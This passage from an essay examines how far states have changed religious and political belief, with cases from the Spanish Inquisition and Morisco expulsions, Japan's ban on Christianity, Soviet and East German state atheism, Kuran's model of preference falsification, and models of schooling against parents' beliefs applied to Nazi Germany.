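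Vidal-Robert's earlier study had found no link with trust, but its surveys recorded only each person's region or province, which could easily hide differences between towns. It also found that Catalan towns that had seen a trial had population growth 0.11 per cent a year lower, an effect that disappeared after the early nineteenth century. Both studies can be right about the economy, because a town that grew slowly for centuries and then kept pace with its neighbours would still be behind them.

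Even if such correlations are sound, which critics of persistence studies doubt, comparing towns cannot show how much the Inquisition helped keep Spain as a whole Catholic. The same laws applied everywhere, and towns with no recorded trials also stayed Catholic. The study measures the effect of seeing more enforcement, which is probably much smaller than the effect of living in a country where every other religion was illegal.

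### Changing beliefs and removing believers

The Inquisition had authority only over baptised Christians. In 1492 the Crown ordered Spain's Jews to convert or leave, partly because it said they were drawing converts back to Judaism. Wikipedia's *Spanish Inquisition* gives an estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 people expelled. Muslims in Castile faced a similar order in 1502, and forced conversions followed in the rest of the country over the next few decades.

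The converts from Islam, called Moriscos, mostly changed in name only. *Medieval genomes from eastern Iberia illuminate the role of Morisco mass deportations* (Oteo-Garcia, Silva and colleagues, 2025) notes that they kept their language and customs and that many went on practising Islam in secret, above all in Valencia, where some people still spoke Arabic in the seventeenth century. In 1609 Philip III ordered the expulsion of all Moriscos. By 1614 Spain had expelled more than 300,000 people, and Valencia had lost over a third of its population. The expulsion was partly an admission that conversion had failed. The king also feared that the Moriscos would help his Muslim enemies abroad, though he would have had less reason to fear this if his government had believed in the conversions.

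Oteo-Garcia and colleagues extracted DNA from twelve people buried in the Valencia region over more than a thousand years. They found North African ancestry in a Christian cemetery as late as the seventeenth century, which suggests that the Christian conquest four hundred years earlier had changed the population little. This ancestry is relatively scarce today, which fits the historical record that the Moriscos were expelled and replaced by settlers. The sample is small, but the documents support the same conclusion.

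Many converts from Judaism, by contrast, stayed and had Catholic descendants. *The Genetic Legacy of Religious Diversity and Intolerance* estimates that on average 19.8 per cent of male-line ancestry in modern Spain and Portugal is Sephardic Jewish and 10.6 per cent North African, and attributes this to large-scale conversion, voluntary or forced. The Jewish figure may be too high, since earlier settlers from the eastern Mediterranean could have brought similar lineages. DNA also cannot show what anybody believed. Still, most of these families eventually became ordinary Catholics, even though many institutions adopted "purity of blood" rules that excluded them. They had usually lived in towns among other Catholics, which probably made it harder for parents to pass on a forbidden religion than it was in the separate villages where many Moriscos lived.

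Spain's religious unity after 1614 is therefore weak evidence that the Inquisition could persuade anyone, since the Crown had achieved much of that unity through expulsions. When the Inquisition closed in 1834, no large Muslim community came out of hiding, because hardly any Muslims were left.

### The ban in Japan

Japan expelled its missionaries but kept most of their converts, so it is a better test than Spain of whether a state can change belief. Catholic missionaries arrived in 1549. In *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*, Nosco (1993) considers reliable the estimates that they had at most about 300,000 followers, or some 2 per cent of the population. Other estimates go as high as 600,000.

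The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, came to see the missions as preparation for a European conquest, and around the start of 1614 it ordered the priests expelled. *The Development of the Temple-Parishioner System* (Tamamuro 2009) follows the campaign in Kokura, a domain in northern Kyushu, where the local lord's officials seized 2,047 Christians. Each one who gave up the faith had to produce four certificates: a personal vow, a guarantee from fellow villagers, a guarantee from the village officials, and a statement from a Buddhist abbot that the former Christian now belonged to his temple.

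This procedure for former Christians gradually became a way of checking everybody. *Local Society and the Temple-Parishioner Relationship within the Bakufu's Governance Structure* (Tamamuro, 2001) reports that the shogunate ordered temple certificates for every Japanese person in 1638 and set a standard form for the village registers in 1671. Officials used that form until 1870. It recorded each household member's age, sect and temple, as well as births, deaths and marriages, so it was useful for much more than finding Christians.

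The government supplemented the registers with other checks. From 1629 officials in Nagasaki took pictures of Jesus or Mary from house to house and made the residents, including monks and samurai, step on them. The government also put households into groups of five whose members were responsible for one another's conduct. In 1638 it put up notices offering 200 silver coins for exposing a priest and 30 or 50 for exposing an ordinary Christian. Two hundred coins could buy rice for a family of four for about twenty years. Tamamuro finds no record that anyone received such large sums, but says that many Christians did inform on others.

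The notices followed a revolt in 1637 on the Shimabara peninsula, near Nagasaki. Famine and a brutal local lord had provoked it, but many of the rebels were Christian, and the shogunate treated it as a religious uprising. *The Shimabara Rebellion and the Ban on Portuguese Ships*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), recounts that the government massacred most of the rebels and in 1639 banned Portuguese ships to keep more missionaries out. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, and the government confined them to a small island at Nagasaki. The last priest in the country died in 1644. Japanese Christians had no new priest for more than two hundred years, whereas priests trained abroad had kept reaching English Catholics under Elizabeth I.

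Counts of the Christians the authorities killed, excluding the rebels, range from about 2,100 to 4,000. In 1657 officials found 608 Christians in Omura, near Nagasaki, and beheaded 411 of them. Many other Christians gave up the faith, but perhaps 150,000 kept practising it in secret.

### How the hidden Christians survived

The mission had always been short of priests, with at most about 140 for the whole country, so lay assistants already taught, baptised in emergencies and held funerals in people's homes. Lay brotherhoods had also organised believers into small groups whose members looked after one another. These arrangements continued after the priests disappeared, so parents could pass on the faith with help from a village organisation that had its own teachers, baptisers and keepers of the church calendar.

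Where most people were Christian, this organisation also defeated the system of group liability. Christians filled whole five-household groups, and sometimes whole villages, so the neighbours who were supposed to report them were Christians too. They registered at a temple, stepped on the images and held the compulsory Buddhist funerals. Afterwards they could obtain forgiveness without a priest by reciting a prayer of contrition from a text the mission had printed in 1603.

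Japan's hidden Christians may not have been as well hidden as they thought. Nosco points out that the authorities persecuted no Christians between 1698 and 1789, and that the shogunate abolished its inquisition office in 1792. In 1805 some peasants near Amakusa, in western Kyushu, killed a cow and offered its meat and blood at a Buddhist altar. The authorities could hardly ignore this, and their inquiry found some 5,200 Christians in four villages. It is hard to believe that local officials and temple priests had never noticed them.

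Officials had good reasons not to look for hidden Christians. An official who found a large Christian community would have to explain why he or his predecessor had missed it, and hidden Christians tended to be quiet farmers who paid their taxes. The lord of the Goto Islands needed settlers so badly that he took in thousands of them. *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter* (Nosco, 2007) argues that believers had gained something close to a private sphere, so long as they conformed in public. The evidence is indirect, but the size of the communities makes it persuasive.

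Japan had the means to find Christians in the eighteenth century but did not use those means for most of the century. The usual description of this history as two and a half centuries of persecution is therefore misleading. The hidden Christians' survival shows that belief can outlast a state that demands only outward compliance. It is weaker evidence of how belief would fare against a state that kept searching as hard as Japan had in the 1650s.

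### The missionaries return

Western powers forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and French priests built a church for foreigners in Nagasaki. In March 1865 a group from the nearby village of Urakami came to the church, and three of the women whispered to Father Bernard Petitjean that they shared his faith. Over the next few months, about 1,300 people from Urakami and a similar number from the nearby hills revealed that they were Christians too.

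Nobody knows the exact number of hidden Christians. One of the French priests estimated 20,000 around Nagasaki, and there were thousands more elsewhere in western Kyushu. Nosco thinks probably no more than half rejoined the Catholic Church. Harrington (1980), in *The Kakure Kirishitan and Their Place in Japan's Religious Tradition*, estimates that about 35,000 refused to rejoin. On these figures, there were several tens of thousands in a country of more than 30 million. Christians had fallen from about 2 per cent of the population in 1614 to well under half of 1 per cent. The ban had removed Christianity from most of the places where it once had followers, although people often tell the story as a failure of persecution.

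The faith had also changed. Christians in separate communities still knew the Lord's Prayer almost word for word, because their ancestors had learned it in Japanese, but the Latin Hail Mary had turned into mostly meaningless syllables. In one version of the Flood story that believers handed down, God warned that the waters would come when the eyes of a temple's guardian dogs turned red, and some children painted them red as a prank. On the island of Ikitsuki, early converts had whipped themselves in penance with a bundle of ropes, which later became a tool for curing the sick and driving out demons. Anyone about to perform a baptism there had to avoid cattle, work and sex, and two of these three rules came from Shinto ideas of purity.

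Baptism and the calendar survived best. The Urakami villagers knew it was Lent when they met Petitjean. One visitor from another community tested the French priests by asking whether they obeyed the head of the Church in Rome and whether they had children. KUNC's *Driven Underground Years Ago, Japan's Hidden Christians Maintain Faith* (2015) reports that believers on Ikitsuki have lost much of the missionaries' teaching but still sing in a form close to that of sixteenth-century Spain. In secrecy, people seem to have preserved what they could memorise and perform much better than what they needed a teacher to explain.

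This helps to explain why so many refused to rejoin the Church. They were loyal to their ancestors' practice, which was no longer quite Catholic, and the French priests often looked down on it. The communities' own leaders, who had held them together, were also reluctant to give up authority. Japan Past & Present's *Japan's Hidden Christians* quotes Miyazaki Kentaro, a historian of the hidden Christians, as saying that their faith had become Japanese "through and through".

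Christianity was still illegal in 1865. Villagers who now refused Buddhist funerals attracted attention, and the shogunate began mass arrests in Urakami in 1867. The shogunate fell the next year, but the new imperial government kept the ban and exiled 3,394 people from Urakami. Western governments protested strongly, and Japan wanted them to revise its unfavourable trade treaties. Japan lifted the ban in 1873, and MLIT's *Revival (1865–)* gives the protests as the main reason.

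The ban had survived fourteen shoguns and the overthrow of the shogunate itself. It ended because of foreign intervention, the first of the four sources of instability listed in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the shogunate had tried to prevent by closing the country. The hidden Christians had kept their faith for two centuries without weakening the ban. Their refusal to hide any longer mattered because foreign diplomats were there to see what happened to them.

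### What happened to the temples

The shogunate wanted to get rid of Christianity and had no particular wish to make people better Buddhists, but its registers transformed Japanese Buddhism. Many villages had no temple that could issue certificates, so the Buddhist sects hurriedly turned local halls and chapels into temples. Tamamuro estimates that nearly 70 per cent of surviving temples began this way.

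Temples soon began to profit from their power to certify people. They charged for certificates and required families to pay for gravestones and a long series of memorial services. Around 1735 somebody forged a law dated 1613, and many temples kept copies. Under its terms, a family that missed services for its ancestors could lose its place on the register and come under suspicion of heresy. Some rulers thought there were too many temples. The lords of Mito and Okayama, two large domains, had nearly 60 per cent of theirs destroyed.

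In the 1870s the government abolished the registration system, and some officials and local people attacked Buddhism itself. Most families stayed with their temples anyway. They had buried their dead there for two centuries and no longer needed the threat of punishment to continue. *Parish (Danka, Terauke) System in Japan* reports that over 90 per cent of Buddhist temples in the country today are parish temples. Yet Tamamuro observes that most Japanese people see them simply as places for funerals and memorial services and do not have very strong faith in Buddhism.

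Christianity has been legal in Japan since 1873, but only about 1 per cent of the population is Christian. The ban may be part of the reason, though Christians were a small minority before it too. The tie between families and their temples has begun to break down only in recent decades, as people leave the countryside. By 2009, nearly 30 per cent of rural temples had no abbot.

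## State atheism in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe

Spain and Japan suppressed minority faiths in countries where most people followed another religion. Communist governments had a harder task because they wanted to end all religion in countries where nearly everyone had one. After the Second World War they applied similar policies across Eastern Europe, with very different results. By 1990 about 69 per cent of East Germans had no religion, while in neighbouring Poland about half of Catholics still attended Mass on an ordinary Sunday, according to the Church's own headcounts.

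### How the Soviet state attacked religion

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that took power in Russia in 1917, expected religion to collapse fairly easily. In *Dreams of Secularization*, the sociologist Froese (2008) writes that they saw the Orthodox Church as a branch of the tsars' government, so they assumed that it could not survive without state support and that belief would fade once the institutions were gone. During the civil war after the revolution, their forces seized church property and killed many priests, monks and nuns.

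Policy varied a good deal between leaders, and sometimes under the same leader. In the 1920s the party relied more on propaganda. Stalin turned to mass closures and arrests in 1929, and by 1939 only a few hundred of roughly 50,000 Orthodox churches were still open. In 1937 and 1938 his police shot tens of thousands of clergy and active believers. In 1943 he wanted the Church's help with the war, so he allowed thousands of churches to reopen. Nikita Khrushchev closed nearly half of those between 1958 and 1964. Leonid Brezhnev's government put pressure on believers mostly through their careers, and Mikhail Gorbachev ended the campaign in the late 1980s. By then atheism had been official doctrine for seventy years, and no earlier Soviet leader had reversed it the way Mary I and Elizabeth I reversed their predecessors' religious settlements.

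The party also backed an atheist organisation that resembled a church, the League of Militant Atheists. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) reports that the League counted 87,000 members in 1926 and 5.67 million in 1932. The 1932 figure is hard to believe because it was more than three times the membership of the Communist Party. About half the members lived in Moscow and Leningrad, and the League never had enough people to carry out its plan for a million local cells by 1937. Its postwar successor, the Knowledge Society, had 2.5 million members by 1970.

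Schools worked atheism into unrelated lessons. In one Russian grammar exercise, pupils recited that a mullah reads from the Koran for money and does not understand it. Teachers sometimes told children to convert a relative to atheism as homework. Many Orthodox families kissed the icons they kept at home, so the League claimed that this was spreading syphilis. Officials also devised Soviet weddings, funerals and baptisms that replaced God with the proletariat and the cross with the hammer and sickle. Adults who openly professed a religion could lose their chance of a university place or a prestigious job.

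Emelian Yaroslavsky, the League's president, hoped to show its success through the 1937 census, which asked people about their religion. Just over 56 per cent said they were believers. The authorities abandoned the analysis, and no later Soviet census included the question. Almost everyone had been religious in 1900, so the share willing to say they believed had fallen by more than 40 percentage points in a generation. Stalin nevertheless regarded the result as a failure, and so does Froese. Admitting to belief was dangerous in 1937, so the true share of believers was probably higher.

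Yaroslavsky told Stalin in the early 1930s that religion was like a nail: "the harder you hit it the deeper it goes". Persecution may have deepened the faith of some who kept it, but there is no sign in the census that it made the population as a whole more religious.

Smaller churches coped better than the Orthodox Church because the tsars had persecuted them too, so they already knew how to recruit discreetly. Evangelicals held Sunday school at children's birthday parties and had their best preachers speak at funerals, where unbelieving relatives would hear them. Froese cites estimates that between 1900 and 1970 the Orthodox share of Russia's population fell from 76 to 28 per cent, while the share of other Christians, excluding Roman Catholics, rose from 11 to 31 per cent. The second group includes "crypto-Christians", however, so some of its apparent growth may be hidden Orthodox believers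 whom the compilers had reclassified.

### Russians return to Orthodoxy, but seldom to church

Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014) compares surveys of Russian adults from 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union broke up, with later ones that asked the same questions.

| Share of Russian adults (%) | 1991 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox Christian | 31 | 72 |
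| No religion | 61 | 18 |
| Believe in God | 38 | 56 |
| At least somewhat religious | 11 | 54 |
| Attend services at least monthly | 2 | 7 |

Many Russians seem to have taken up Orthodoxy for the first time after 1991. Froese maintains that most people in Soviet Russia believed in God throughout, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1991 figure of 38 per cent unless many people were still afraid to answer honestly. If the later increase had come mainly from believers who no longer needed to hide, most of it should have happened quickly. Instead, the share of Russians with a religion rose almost as much between 1998 and 2008 as between 1991 and 1998. Orthodox identity also grew slightly more among people under 50 than among older people.

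Russians often took up Orthodoxy without believing in God. By 2008 at least 16 per cent of Russian adults called themselves Orthodox but did not say they believed in God, because the share who called themselves Orthodox was 16 percentage points larger than the share who said they believed.

The share of Russians who identify as Orthodox has since fallen. The Pillar's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll of 1,501 adults that Russia's Public Opinion Foundation carried out in February and March 2026 for an Orthodox university in Moscow. In the poll, 65 per cent identified as Orthodox, down from 78 per cent fifteen years earlier. Among the Orthodox, 32 per cent never attended services, up from 28 per cent. A priest in Ulyanovsk objected that attendance at his own church was rising.

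Both could be right, because committed believers have become more observant. Among active Orthodox Christians, the share who took communion at least monthly rose from 14 per cent in 2011 to 64 per cent in 2026. Among all Orthodox Russians, it rose only from 2 to 5 per cent. If both surveys defined "active" the same way, the active group must have shrunk from about a seventh of the Orthodox to about a twelfth. Some of the apparent rise in devotion may therefore come from less devout people leaving the group.

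Russians returned to Orthodox identity more readily than to church services partly because the identity is partly ethnic. Elena Prutskova, a sociologist at the university that commissioned the survey, distinguishes a small committed core from a much larger group for whom being Orthodox is part of being Russian. People in the larger group can adopt the identity without learning anything, whereas regular communion requires fasting and confession, which few parents could have taught their children by 1991. The state also encouraged the identity. Malakhov and Letnyakov, who study religion in Russian public life, argue that its return was driven from above as part of nation-building, for reasons more ideological than religious. Soviet rule was only partly responsible for low attendance. Froese notes that Russians went to church little by European standards even in the early nineteenth century,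 when the tsars' support gave the clergy little reason to attract them.

### East Germany

Soviet forces occupied eastern Germany in 1945, and the Communist state founded there in 1949 lasted until 1990. The best study of its religious policy is *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf, 2020). In 1950, 80.5 per cent of East Germans were Protestant, 11 per cent were Catholic and 7.6 per cent had no religion. By 1990, the Protestant share had fallen to 24 per cent and the Catholic share to 4.6 per cent. In West Germany, the share with no religion rose from 3.7 per cent to only 11 or 12 per cent over the same period.

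The East German government killed far fewer clergy than Stalin had, and focused on the young. It removed religious teaching from state schools, ran party youth groups in the afternoons, and in 1954 introduced the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony. Fourteen-year-olds took part after a year of classes, at the same time of year as Protestant confirmation. They pledged loyalty to the state, received a book, and often had their first glass of alcohol. The ceremony was officially voluntary, but teachers ridiculed those who refused, and universities often rejected them.

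At first few families were interested. Then in 1958 the government put heavy pressure on schools and workplaces, and 74 per cent of the age group took part that year. The share of fourteen-year-olds who were confirmed fell from around 80 per cent at the start of the decade to 33 per cent in the same year. The share of babies who were baptised fell from 86 per cent in 1950 to 28 per cent in 1970. Stolz and colleagues argue that religious parents gave way because they did not want to ruin their children's prospects. After that, the decline sustained itself, because children who grew up without religion had none to pass on.

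To check that this was more than ordinary secularisation, Stolz and colleagues tested a model by the sociologist David Voas. In this model, European countries all lose their religion along the same curve over about two centuries and differ only in when they start. The model correctly classified 91 per cent of West Germans as religious, secular or in between, but only 68 per cent of East Germans. It fits East Germany much better on the assumption that the decline began many decades earlier there than in the West, but church records rule this out, because people in the two areas were leaving the churches at almost the same rate before 1945.

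Emigration cannot explain much of the change either, although 3.4 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. Even if all of them had been religious, their departure would have raised the share of the population without a religion by only 1.7 percentage points, because that share was small at the start. It actually rose by 17.6 points in those years.

Surveys of Protestants and people without a religion in 1992, 2002 and 2012 show that the change went beyond church membership. Across the three surveys, 55 per cent of East Germans did not believe in God, compared with 16 per cent of West Germans. Two-thirds of East Germans never attended a service, compared with 30 per cent in the West. Stolz and colleagues calculate that more than 90 per cent of the gap in both belief and attendance is accounted for by the larger number of easterners who had left the church or never belonged to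 one. This is weaker evidence of what caused the gap, since people also leave a church because they have stopped believing. The sudden fall in confirmations in 1958 is better evidence that the state was responsible.

East Germany has had religious freedom since 1990, and its churches have continued to shrink. Plough's *Why We're Still Atheists* puts Protestants at under 15 per cent of the population in 2022 and Catholics at about 5 per cent.

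### Poland and Czechia

Poland's Communists also took religion out of schools, obstructed church building and held back the careers of believers. They interned the head of the Polish Church, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, from 1953 to 1956, which made him a hero. In 1978 the cardinals elected a Polish pope, John Paul II, and in the 1980s the Church sheltered the opposition around the trade union Solidarity.

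Stolz and colleagues suggest four reasons why the East German government succeeded where the Polish one failed. Protestants on average practise less than Catholics and identify less strongly with their church. East German officials worked gradually and systematically, which avoided creating martyrs. In Poland being Catholic was part of being Polish, while after Hitler no German church could gain much by appealing to national pride. And East German churches had already been through twelve years of Nazi rule. These reasons are plausible, but Stolz and colleagues call them tentative, and we cannot tell from two countries how much each one mattered. The last reason is perhaps the weakest, because the Nazis persecuted the Polish clergy far more brutally than the German clergy.

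Polish Catholicism weakened more after communism than under it. According to Church headcounts, Sunday attendance fell from about half of Catholics in 1990 to below 30 per cent by the early 2020s. The Church may have owed some of its earlier strength to being the one large institution that the communist government did not control.

Czechia is the only other former Soviet satellite with levels of unbelief close to East Germany's, but it seems to have reached them differently. In the comparison by Stolz and colleagues, Czechs are very far along the common European curve but close to it, so their unbelief looks more like the late stage of a long decline. Many Czechs were ready to abandon Catholicism, which had itself been imposed on them. The Habsburgs had forced Bohemia back to it after 1620, and many Czech nationalists later associated the Church with rule from Vienna. More than a million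 Czechs left the Church in the years after independence in 1918, three decades before the Communists took power.

### Did the campaign fail?

In the 1990s several scholars thought state atheism had failed outright. The sociologist Andrew Greeley wrote that "St. Vladimir has routed Karl Marx", which the German article *Renaissance des Religiösen* quotes as typical of the time. *The Science of Soviet Atheism* (Smolkin, 2019) also concludes that the Soviet Union never produced an atheist society, despite moving from repression to subtler methods.

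Froese explains the failure with a theory that treats churches as competing firms. A church protected by the state doesn't need to win anyone over, so it becomes dull and people lose interest. Scientific atheism, the official Soviet doctrine, was a monopoly of this kind. Its promoters answered to the party rather than to an audience, and its ceremonies were copied from religious ones. On this theory, demand for religion stays roughly constant, so people should return to religion as soon as somebody is free to supply it.

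East Germans did not return to religion. The sociologist David Martin, in Christianity Today (2009), treats East Germany as a test case for the importance of culture and upbringing, against the idea that demand for religion is constant. Froese and Pfaff, in *Explaining a Religious Anomaly* (2005), accept that demand there has fallen, but attribute this to two centuries of state interference in the supply of religion, not to modernisation. Their explanation accounts for East Germany but weakens the theory of constant demand, because it implies that governments can reduce demand by restricting supply.

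*The Role of the State in the Repression and Revival of Religiosity* (Müller and Neundorf, 2012) compares the beliefs of different generations across Eastern Europe and concludes that socialist governments did influence what people believed. It also finds a slight religious revival in several countries after 1989, which it attributes to democratic states making religion seem plausible again. This account fits the evidence better than the view that state atheism failed completely, because it allows for lasting religious losses in Russia and East Germany and for a Russian recovery that grew as the state's attitude changed. It does not by itself explain why religion in Poland declined so little, which seems to depend more on the position each church held before the Communists arrived.

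Calling East German unbelief "forced" can also be misleading now, because most living East Germans never had a religion to give up under pressure. *“Forced” Secularity?* (Wohlrab-Sahr, 2011) argues that researchers should take seriously the possibility that people living under the dictatorship came to find a secular outlook convincing for their own reasons.

### Attitudes to the state

Communist governments also wanted people to look to the state for their security. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans still did so more than West Germans after reunification, but that the gap was narrowing. In 2007 they estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations. Twenty-seven years after reunification, the gap remained and was closing more slowly than before. It existed even among people born after 1990, who could have learned this attitude only from their families or surroundings.

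The estimate depends on what the two populations were like originally. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln regarded East and West Germans as almost indistinguishable, culturally and economically, before 1945. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) dispute this on three grounds in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. First, many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the war. Second, the war and the occupying armies affected the two sides differently. Third, about a fifth of the East German population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample.

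This objection weakens the findings about redistribution more than those about religion. The church records and emigration figures largely answer it for religion, but no comparable record shows what Germans in 1950 thought about the welfare state. People who disliked a state-run economy had an obvious reason to leave, and those who stayed may have supported it more from the start.

### Why nobody expected 1989

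Communist rule in Eastern Europe ended within a few months, to the surprise of the governments, their opponents and foreign observers. The economist Timur Kuran had just published a theory of such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something that one privately opposes. Lenin was also surprised by a revolution, having told an audience in Switzerland in early 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

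In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x*, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's, and an estimate *S* of the share of the population that publicly backs the opposition, weighted by influence. The payoff from siding with the opposition is *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*), and the payoff from siding with the government is *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*). *F* and *f* are the social rewards of belonging to each side, which increase as that side grows. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. People join the opposition when the payoff from doing so exceeds the payoff from siding with the government. Everyone therefore has a threshold for how large the opposition must be before they join it, and those who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

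Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, each number being how many others must already be protesting before that person will join. The person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, and nothing else changed, the first person would protest alone. The two groups have almost the same opinions of their government, so even someone with an accurate survey of private opinion might not be able to tell which one was about to revolt.

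Kuran applied this reasoning to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argues that people made Communist governments look invincible by hiding how much they despised them. Then events in one country changed what people in the next thought they could risk. Hungarians marched in the spring of 1989, and Solidarity won Poland's elections in June. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October, when the securityforces held back. Two weeks later, perhaps 300,000 people took part. Czechoslovakia's revolution began with demonstrations little more than a week after the Berlin Wall opened. Gorbachev's plain unwillingness to send troops also helped.

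Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because nobody can observe people's thresholds until they act on them. It could explain almost any revolution, or the absence of one. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) provides some support. It tested a refined version of the model in computer simulations and found that it produces rare but sweeping collapses. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* gives organisers more of the credit. Kuran's model can include them as people who are unusually good at detecting and exposing a government's weakness.

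Silence may also change what people privately think if it lasts long enough. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's ideas, argues that people who never hear a view may stop thinking of it. This could be why East Germans turned out to have been hiding political views but not religious belief. The Leipzig marches set out after prayers in the city's churches, and fourteen pastors sat in the parliament elected in March 1990. Yet East Germans left the churches at the highest rate on record just after the dictatorship fell, mostly to avoid church tax.

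## Schooling against home beliefs in Germany, the United States and China

The East German government made its largest gains against religion by pressuring fourteen-year-olds through their schools. A ruler can use schools to change the next generation, but children also learn from their parents, who may teach them the opposite. Three natural experiments, in which events gave some people a new kind of schooling but not others, had very different results. Nazi schooling left Germans more anti-Semitic into old age. A ban on the German language in American schools seems to have made German-American children more attached to their German identity. New textbooks in China moved students closer to the government's views.

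### How parents respond to a school

In 2000 and 2001 the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published a model of how children acquire a cultural trait, such as a religion or a national identity. Parents pass on their own trait with probability *d*, which depends on their effort. If they fail, the child copies an adult picked at random. A share *q* of adults have the parents' trait, so the child acquires it with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

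Suppose that *d* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3. The child then has a 65 per cent chance of taking the parents' trait, with 0.5 coming from the parents and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from other people. If a school controls everything the child hears outside the home and keeps the trait out, the 0.15 disappears and the chance falls to 50 per cent. But if the parents respond by raising their effort, *d*, to 0.7, the school has caused a backlash, because the chance is now 70 per cent, higher than before the school stepped in.

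Carvalho, Koyama and Williams, in *Resisting Education*, work out when parents would go this far. They add a school that wins over the child with probability *s* if the parents fail. Parents gain Δ, a number between 0 and 1, if the child keeps their trait, and lose *d*²/2 by making effort *d*. Their best level of effort is *d* = Δ[1 − (1 − *s*)*q*]. They work harder as the school gets stronger, because they can rely less on other people to teach the child.

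If *q* is 0.3, parents with a Δ of about 0.71 choose an effort of 0.5 when the school is neutral and 0.71 when it is at full strength, almost exactly as in the example. Parents with a Δ of 0.5 also raise their effort, from 0.35 to 0.5, but their child's chance of keeping the trait still falls, from 54.5 to 50 per cent. Against a school at full strength, a backlash occurs only if Δ is above 1/(2 − *q*), or about 0.59 here. The threshold is lower for smaller groups, because their children would have learned little of the trait from strangers anyway. Backlash within families is therefore most likely in small minorities that care strongly about their identity.

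Parents can also resist by taking their children out of education early, organising to change the curriculum, or founding their own schools. In the model, dropping out only slows the decline of a forbidden trait, whereas extra teaching at home prevents the school from eliminating it. This result assumes that parents can teach their children whatever they like without anyone informing on them.

Carvalho and colleagues also simulate a society where people with the official trait care little about which trait their children adopt, while everyone else cares a great deal. The official trait settles at about 9 per cent of the population with neutral schools, 36 per cent with schools at about two-thirds strength, and 20 per cent with schools at full strength. They call the drop from 36 to 20 per cent a backlash, although the trait remains more common than it is with neutral schools.

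### Nazi schooling

The Nazis brought racial hatred into every subject. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Taught to hate*, quote an arithmetic problem that gave Germany's total and Jewish populations in 1933, called the Jews aliens, and asked pupils for the percentage of aliens. After school, children had to attend the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook were about race.

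In surveys from 1996 and 2006, Germans born in the 1930s were far more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites, but their average opinion of Jews was only modestly more negative. Voigtländer and Voth measured average opinion by averaging the answers to all seven survey questions about Jews, including how people would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family. On a scale from 1 to 7, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than other respondents, who averaged 3.15. Both men and women born in the 1920s also scored higher.

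To find out whether attitudes at home mattered, the researchers used election results from before the First World War. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood for the national parliament. They never won many votes nationally, but took more than 40 per cent in some districts. These votes are a rough guide to what the parents and grandparents of the Nazis' pupils believed. In the third of districts that had supported these parties most, nearly 8 per cent of survey respondents of all ages were committed anti-Semites, compared with a little over 2 per cent in the third that had supported them least.

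Nazi schooling did not need existing prejudice to work, but it had a larger effect where anti-Semitic parties had won votes. The estimates imply that people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites where the parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where they had won 10 per cent. An earlier draft, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found a much weaker effect in areas with substantial support for left-wing parties.

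The simple model does not predict this pattern well. If parents' effort stays the same, a school can win over only children who would otherwise not have held the belief, and there are fewer of these where the belief is already common. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already thinks. If so, a child who had heard complaints about Jews at home would have found the lessons easier to believe.

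They think schools and the Hitler Youth did more than radio or film to make children anti-Semitic. Some cities had many more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head than others, but none of these differences predicted how anti-Semitic the children became. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. However, the case for schooling rests on ruling out the alternatives, because schooling changed everywhere at once and left no unchanged schools for comparison. Children could also hear a radio without their parents subscribing.

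People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and the loss of fathers, and their schools got worse for reasons unrelated to the curriculum. The regime expelled 8 per cent of teachers in 1933 alone. Akbulut-Yuksel, Okoye and Yuksel (2017), in *Learning to Participate in Politics*, found that Germans who were young at the time and lived in areas with larger Jewish populations, where there were more expulsions, ended up with less schooling, lower wages and less trust in others. Such hardships might have made a generation more suspicious in general, but they do not easily explain why its hostility to Jews was greatest where anti-Semitic parties had once done well. Voigtländer and Voth still found the difference after controlling for education.

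There is little evidence that parents who disliked the lessons managed to turn their children against them. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were. Anti-Semitism seems to have reached the next generation too, despite the Allies' attempt to re-educate the country after 1945. In towns where the 1930s group was especially anti-Semitic, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than the town's voting history would suggest.

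### The ban on German in American schools

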